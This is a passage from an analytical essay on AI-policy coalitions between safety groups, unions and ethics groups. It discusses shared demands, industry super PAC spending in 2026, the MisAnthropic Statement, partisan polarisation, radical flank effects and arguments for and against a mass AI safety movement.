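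| Worker consultation | Mostly indifferent: absent from ARI's minimum | Support in principle: DAIR on exploitative labour practices | Support: AFL-CIO principles in Gila Herald | Support, as members of the AFL-CIO |
| Data centre moratorium | Indifferent: absent from ARI's minimum | Sympathetic: Devlin cites marches against data centres | Split: nurses and professors for it, AFL-CIO and teachers' federation not | Opposed: electricians and plumbers |
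| Ban on superintelligence | Mostly support: Future of Life Institute, ControlAI | Mostly indifferent: DAIR rejects talk of apocalypse | Some support: SAG-AFTRA and teachers' federation signed the declaration | Probably opposed: some leaders want to beat China |

None of the four opposes testing or incident reporting, so these are the natural core of a joint programme. But proposals differ in what they would test. SB 1047 would have required tests of a few very large models for their ability to cause mass death, while the *Blueprint* calls for testing even modest programs that screen job applicants. A threshold based on computing power excludes those programs, and Newsom used that gap in his veto. A bill that sets a duty for each kind of system would remove his argument and require little compromise from safety groups.

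Worker consultation is the easiest demand for a safety group to adopt. It doesn't conflict with anything in ARI's letter, and without it unions have no reason to use their influence on testing. Shuler made the general case when Sen. Mark Kelly's office announced a bipartisan letter in support of the AFL-CIO's principles, saying that workers' voices must be "centered in the adoption of new technologies". A safety group that adds consultation to its list of demands also has to lobby for it. Employers fought the "No Robo Bosses" bill hard, and if the group never lobbies, unions will learn that they can't rely on its support.

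The moratorium and the superintelligence ban divide the groups, so partners who want them can campaign in their own names. The groups behind the London march in February tried another solution, asking the British government for both binding citizens' assemblies on AI and a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). These demands could conflict, because an assembly might decide against the pause. Campaigners who promise to carry out its decisions would then have to choose between the public's consent and their own view of the danger.

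## Keeping a coalition together: money, parties and radical groups

Coalition partners who agree on their demands can still fall out over who pays for the campaign, which political party it helps and what its angriest supporters do. There are usually warning signs before these disputes, and campaigners have tried various ways to prevent them.

### Who profits from the rule

Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists objected to drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked having their legal competitors shut for a day. The economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that much regulation has both kinds of supporter. Moral campaigners provide a public reason for the law, the interested party gains from it, and politicians, who need resources to get elected,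 can please both. Officials also like a simple rule because it is easy to administer.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". It is useful for predicting which version of a law an interested party will support. A bootlegger wants the bars closed and his customers still wanting to drink, so he would lose interest if the Baptists started persuading people to give up alcohol. The theory can't settle whether a law is good, since the Baptists may be right about drink.

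Yandle thought labour as well as industry wanted protection from competition and new technology. The Teamsters' demand for a safety driver in robotaxis fits his theory well, because it might save lives and would save jobs. Accusing a union of self-interest does it little harm, since it openly defends its members' jobs. An AI company that asks for safety rules is more vulnerable to the charge, because it says it is acting for everyone.

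Critics in 2023 suspected that warnings of catastrophe served the companies, but there was little political spending to examine then. By September 2026 AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups tied to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The donors backed opposing sides. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums), opened in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. It supports lighter regulation and planned to spend $125 million in 2026. Public First, a rival network that supports tighter rules, followed months later. Anthropic gave Public First's non-profit arm, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July.

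The priorities of Public First Action, a group Anthropic funds, only partly fit the view that Anthropic is a "bootlegger", a company that supports regulation for profit. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists some of them. Export controls on AI chips would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and transparency rules would probably cost a large company less than a new one. But the group also opposes overriding state laws unless there is a strong federal standard, which could leave Anthropic dealing with dozens of different state laws. A company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to fund a group with that position.

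People also disagree about what the money was for. Bloomberg Government headlined its February report *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), but Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence" any candidate's election. The restriction is real, but a group that receives money for education can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Public First Action had raised over $80 million in all by the end of June, as Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported, so Anthropic's first gift made up at most a quarter of the total.

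The best evidence of a commercial ally's motives is how it treats the clause that would hurt its business most. If a partner supports reporting rules but avoids discussing outside audits or a power to stop training, the others should ask why before a bill is in committee.

### One candidate, several donors

Such donors ended up behind the same candidate in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district: Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two networks together spent $21.3 million for and against him, out of $50.7 million on all primaries.

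The Guardrails Alliance, backed by unions and technology workers, also supported Bores. Blavity reports that the group had raised about $5 million, hoped for at least $15 million more, and spent $250,000 on him, slightly more than 1% of what the two big networks spent on the race. Bores's own advertising featured Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. A union member and a donor worried about catastrophe could therefore both support him while voters mostly heard about child welfare.

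He lost to Micah Lasher in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes him as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Having lost, he has reason to think so, but the industry's fund did become more cautious. By late October only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million.

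Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. That overstates the results, because Republicans lost the House, and candidates without AI money lost too.

Coalitions that endorse candidates can also learn from the cryptocurrency industry, which pioneered this kind of spending. Its main fund, Fairshake, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. An AI coalition that publishes its own success rate should count only the close races.

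The funding gap between the donors matters beyond elections. Valocchi found that control of funding helped decide which frame prevailed in the civil rights movement. A union-backed fund with $5 million will likewise struggle to keep worker consultation on a joint list when its partners have $80 million. Separate accounts protect the fund's independence but don't increase its influence, which has to come from members who vote, strike or knock on doors.

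### A shared opponent

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". They say the company has weakened its safety pledges but still uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, and they conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

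The names are remarkable for their range:

- Nate Soares, Max Tegmark and three leaders of PauseAI signed from AI safety.
- Rumman Chowdhury, who works on auditing AI systems, and Émile Torres, a fierce critic of longtermism, signed too.
- Guillaume Verdon founded the accelerationist movement, whose members want AI built as fast as possible.
- Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, and his company depends on models that anyone can download.
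- Mary Rasenberger runs the Authors Guild, and Bill McKibben is the climate writer who proposed a "human environmentalism".

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed.

The statement is framed around a specific culprit, which the 2023 extinction statement lacked, rather than a list of demands. Its only remedy is to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, so no signatory had to say whether governments should license AI companies or leave them alone. Its accusation that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation" also covers opposite complaints. The Center for AI Safety says that the company lobbied to weaken safety bills, but an accelerationist can sign the same words because he thinks Anthropic wanted too much regulation.

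The suspicion that the statement raises about Anthropic also applies to some of the signatories. Wolf's company and River AI, which another signatory runs, could gain if customers or investors lost confidence in Anthropic. Both signatories may be sincere, but their position fits the pattern Yandle described, in which moral arguments and commercial interests support the same cause.

Anthropic's conduct has a more charitable explanation. In February, it dropped its promises to pause unilaterally and made its first gift to Public First Action. A company might do both because it thinks it is useless for one developer to stop alone and wants to pay for a campaign to bind everybody. But a company buying a reputation might do the same, so we can't tell from these two decisions which explanation is right.

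None of the 92 people listed on the statement's website at its launch gave a trade union as an affiliation. The statement doesn't mention work, so union leaders had little reason to sign it. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the offering went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, the largest sum ever. A common opponent can bring a thousand people together in days, but the alliance is likely to break up once somebody proposes a bill.

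A smaller problem is that accounts of who organised the campaign differ. The press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the Center for AI Safety as having "joined" a coalition, while the centre's newsletter describes the statement as "led by" the centre. The campaign would do well to be exact about this, since it accuses a company of misleading branding.

### When a party wins

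The political scientist Michael Heaney and the sociologist Fabio Rojas studied how a movement can shrink when the party many of its members support wins elections. They surveyed 5,398 people at American antiwar protests from 2007 to 2009, as the crowds fell from tens or hundreds of thousands to a few thousand at most. Many Democrats had marched partly because they opposed George W. Bush. They stopped coming as their party won Congress and then the presidency, although the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan continued and Barack Obama sent more troops to Afghanistan.

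An AI group can look for this early by asking new supporters why they joined and watching whether they object when their own party does what they oppose. The Guardrails Alliance is at risk because one of its leaders, Shaunna Thomas, launched it as a way to stop an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector". Supporters who joined to oppose Trump may drift away under a Democratic president. The protesters who blocked Hakeem Jeffries's office in November were willing to challenge their own side, which had just won the House, but only 23 people were arrested there.

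Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, launched Public First, which recruits the parties separately through a super PAC for each. Each super PAC can describe AI in terms its party's voters like, and one of them will still have allies in power after a change of government. But the arrangement doesn't bring the two sets of voters into contact, so an opponent could split the coalition by offering one party a deal. PauseAI US instead uses one bipartisan message. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, told Transformer that climate change had become polarised and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs".

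So far American voters have not divided over AI as they have over climate. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that the parties agreed about priorities and disagreed about the president:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety before innovation | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 15% |
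| Disapprove of it | 86% | 18% | 50% |
| Not sure | 10% | 42% | 36% |

The Republicans' uncertainty is the most interesting figure. In the same poll, 77 per cent of them approved of Trump's performance in general, so many who normally support him had not yet taken his side on AI. A July survey also found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*).

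Neither party has a clear lead on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll found that voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats with AI (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. Such different results probably mean voters haven't thought much about the question.

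In September Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as "a HOAX". Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, countered his claim that Democrats had invented the backlash by citing a poll in which 47 per cent of Republicans opposed data centres. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected over 10,000 Twitter posts and found that attempts to tie AI safety to the "woke left" rose sharply after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Accounts linked to the industry's political groups and the White House wrote many of these posts. Johnston is an advocate who later signed the November statement, and he searched for accounts that were already pushing this story, so his data are better evidence of what those accounts did than of who directed them. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) is an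 example of the argument, portraying AI safety experts as a "partisan class" that only pretends to be neutral.

Fear of falling behind China may divide voters more than insults do. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split over whether to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. A Republican can accept everything a safety group says about the danger and still oppose its remedy, and that objection is harder to answer than the charge that the danger is a hoax.

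*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from the safety community, proposes that campaigners avoid polarisation by taking part only in the politics their goal requires, such as treaties and licensing, and keeping quiet about immigration, feminism or the Middle East. This is sensible for a safety group but nearly impossible for a coalition, because an organisation that opposes face recognition over its use by police on immigrants cannot keep quiet about immigration. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends roughly the opposite approach, building an alliance against concentrated power with unions, churches and movements such as No Kings, which organises protests against Trump. That would bring in committed organisers, but also the problem Heaney and Rojas found.

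Partners can limit the damage by speaking only for themselves on subjects outside the coalition's shared work. They can also agree in advance to criticise any political party that breaks a promise, and to do so at the first opportunity, while they have little to lose by it.

### Radical groups

The sociologist Herbert Haines examined the income of American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. He found that outside donors gave the moderate groups more as Black radicals became more prominent, apparently because the moderates now looked like the people to deal with. Haines's figures can't separate the radicals' influence from everything else that happened in those years. He called the influence of a movement's extreme wing on its moderates the radical flank effect, and stressed that it can be positive or negative. Moderates often fear the negative kind, in which extremists discredit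 them.

In two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group can increase support for a moderate one in the animal rights and climate movements. The researchers varied the radical group that participants read about but kept the moderate group the same. When the radicals used extreme tactics such as damaging property, people felt closer to the moderates and supported them more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect. This suggests that demanding a worldwide halt to AI development may not, by itself, make a law requiring AI testing look modest.

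The experiments measured one audience's opinion of a group that was clearly separate from the radicals. They left out police, funders and opponents who want to blur the difference. Radical tactics also tend to make people dislike the radicals, and sometimes the cause. Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads, with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, but the public disliked the tactic, and the organisations that made progress were more moderate. Cathy Rogers, who worked on the lab's research, told Transformer that violence can leave a whole movement "tarnished".

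AI campaigners have mostly been cautious. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a company could easily ignore a short demonstration. Campaigners are most likely to split over peaceful lawbreaking, such as blocking a door, which some activists regard as an honourable tradition and others think helps their opponents.

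Late in 2025, OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown after the authorities and the company's security staff warned of a threat. Transformer's early report attributed the purported threat to an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. An early report of an alleged threat is no basis for judging what the person did or intended, or for judging the many campaigners who had no part in it. But the incident shows how quickly one person's alleged actions can affect other groups, since PauseAI had to issue a statement about somebody in another organisation.

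A coalition can prepare by writing down which tactics its members will not use, deciding who speaks in an emergency, and making it easy for members to report a colleague who talks about violence. These rules are mainly meant to protect people, though they also protect reputations. Partners that accept civil disobedience can organise it under their own name, as New York Communities for Change did in Brooklyn, so that the others can stay out of it.

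### The case against a mass movement

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, September 2025) argues that these difficulties are reason enough not to start one. Some of his arguments are stronger than others.

His most original argument is that useful AI policy changes as the technology does, but a movement finds it hard to change its demands because supporters see the change as betrayal. If people had marched for a pause at the level of GPT-4, or for rules on models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, their demand would already be unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, whereas nobody can see the risk of extinction fall.

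This is a good argument against putting a number on a placard. It is much weaker against a demand for independent testing or for a regulator with the power to update its rules, since neither depends on a particular threshold. Compulsory incident reporting would produce a count similar to that of road deaths, though it would cover only accidents that people survive.

Leicht predicts that a broad campaign would drop existential risk because arguments about loss of control have never drawn large protests, so organisers would have to recruit on jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, made a similar complaint to Transformer. He said that people with a poor understanding of the subject would overwhelm an alliance, and gave arguments about data centres' water use as an example. Safety groups should take this concern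 seriously, but a union would see jobs as the campaign's purpose and catastrophe as the distraction.

His third worry is that organisers will undermine the support they already have. He argues that the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws because senators believed the opposition was spontaneous. If safety donors had been paying for it, the industry would have said so, and officials would have discounted even the opposition that was genuine. He also thinks extremists would harm experts funded by the same donors.

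The attacks of September 2026 partly support his view, since critics accused safety advocates of running a bought campaign. But many of the attacks targeted METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and they followed a resignation and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. Experts who had never organised a march were attacked anyway, so keeping the public out would not have protected them.

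Leicht prefers narrow organisations that each speak for one constituency. He praises Encode, which pairs young people's advocacy with laws against child abuse images, and suggests similar groups for labour or for artists and copyright. Several such groups acting together would form a coalition. His argument therefore counts much more strongly against one broad movement than against an alliance between an existing safety institute, ethics group and union.

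He favours narrow groups partly because outsiders would not identify them as safety organisations. This is also a weakness in his proposal, because if safety donors funded the groups and a journalist found out, the hidden funding would make a better news story than any march. The groups could avoid this by disclosing their donors from the start.

Transformer's article on "normies" replies that a broader base may be the only way for the safety field to get what it wants. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK points to the campaign against the British slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with mass support and defeated a deeply entrenched trade. That took 20 years, from the founding of the campaign's committee in 1787 to the act of 1807, which is a long time for people who expect superintelligence soon. Rogers draws a more useful lesson from the climate movement, whose factions disagree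 about nearly everything but, in her view, hold together because they all want to slow and reverse the heating of the planet. She doubts that AI campaigners have such a shared aim and suggests that they meet regularly to look for one.

### Words that mean different things

Members of a coalition might share a word but not an aim. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the term "conflationary alliance" for a group that unites around a word its members understand differently. His example was "consciousness", which people agree is precious partly because they don't notice that they are describing different things. Some people in AI safety fear that a broad campaign would have the same problem. The term "AI" is already vague, and "safe", "control" and "guardrails" are nearly as vague.

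A coalition may need some vagueness, but it is more likely to last if its members are vague about their reasons than about the rule they want. In Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, partners accept the same rule for different reasons, and their agreement can survive a vote in a legislature. Members of a conflationary alliance share a word but disagree about the rule, so their agreement fails as soon as somebody drafts the text.

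Coalition partners can check in an afternoon whether they mean the same thing by "human control". Each writes down separately what it would require of a warehouse where software sets the pace of work, and of a company whose AI is helping to design its successor. If the safety group has no answer for the warehouse, or the union has none for the AI company, they can still work together on incident reporting, but they should stop telling their members that they all want the same thing.
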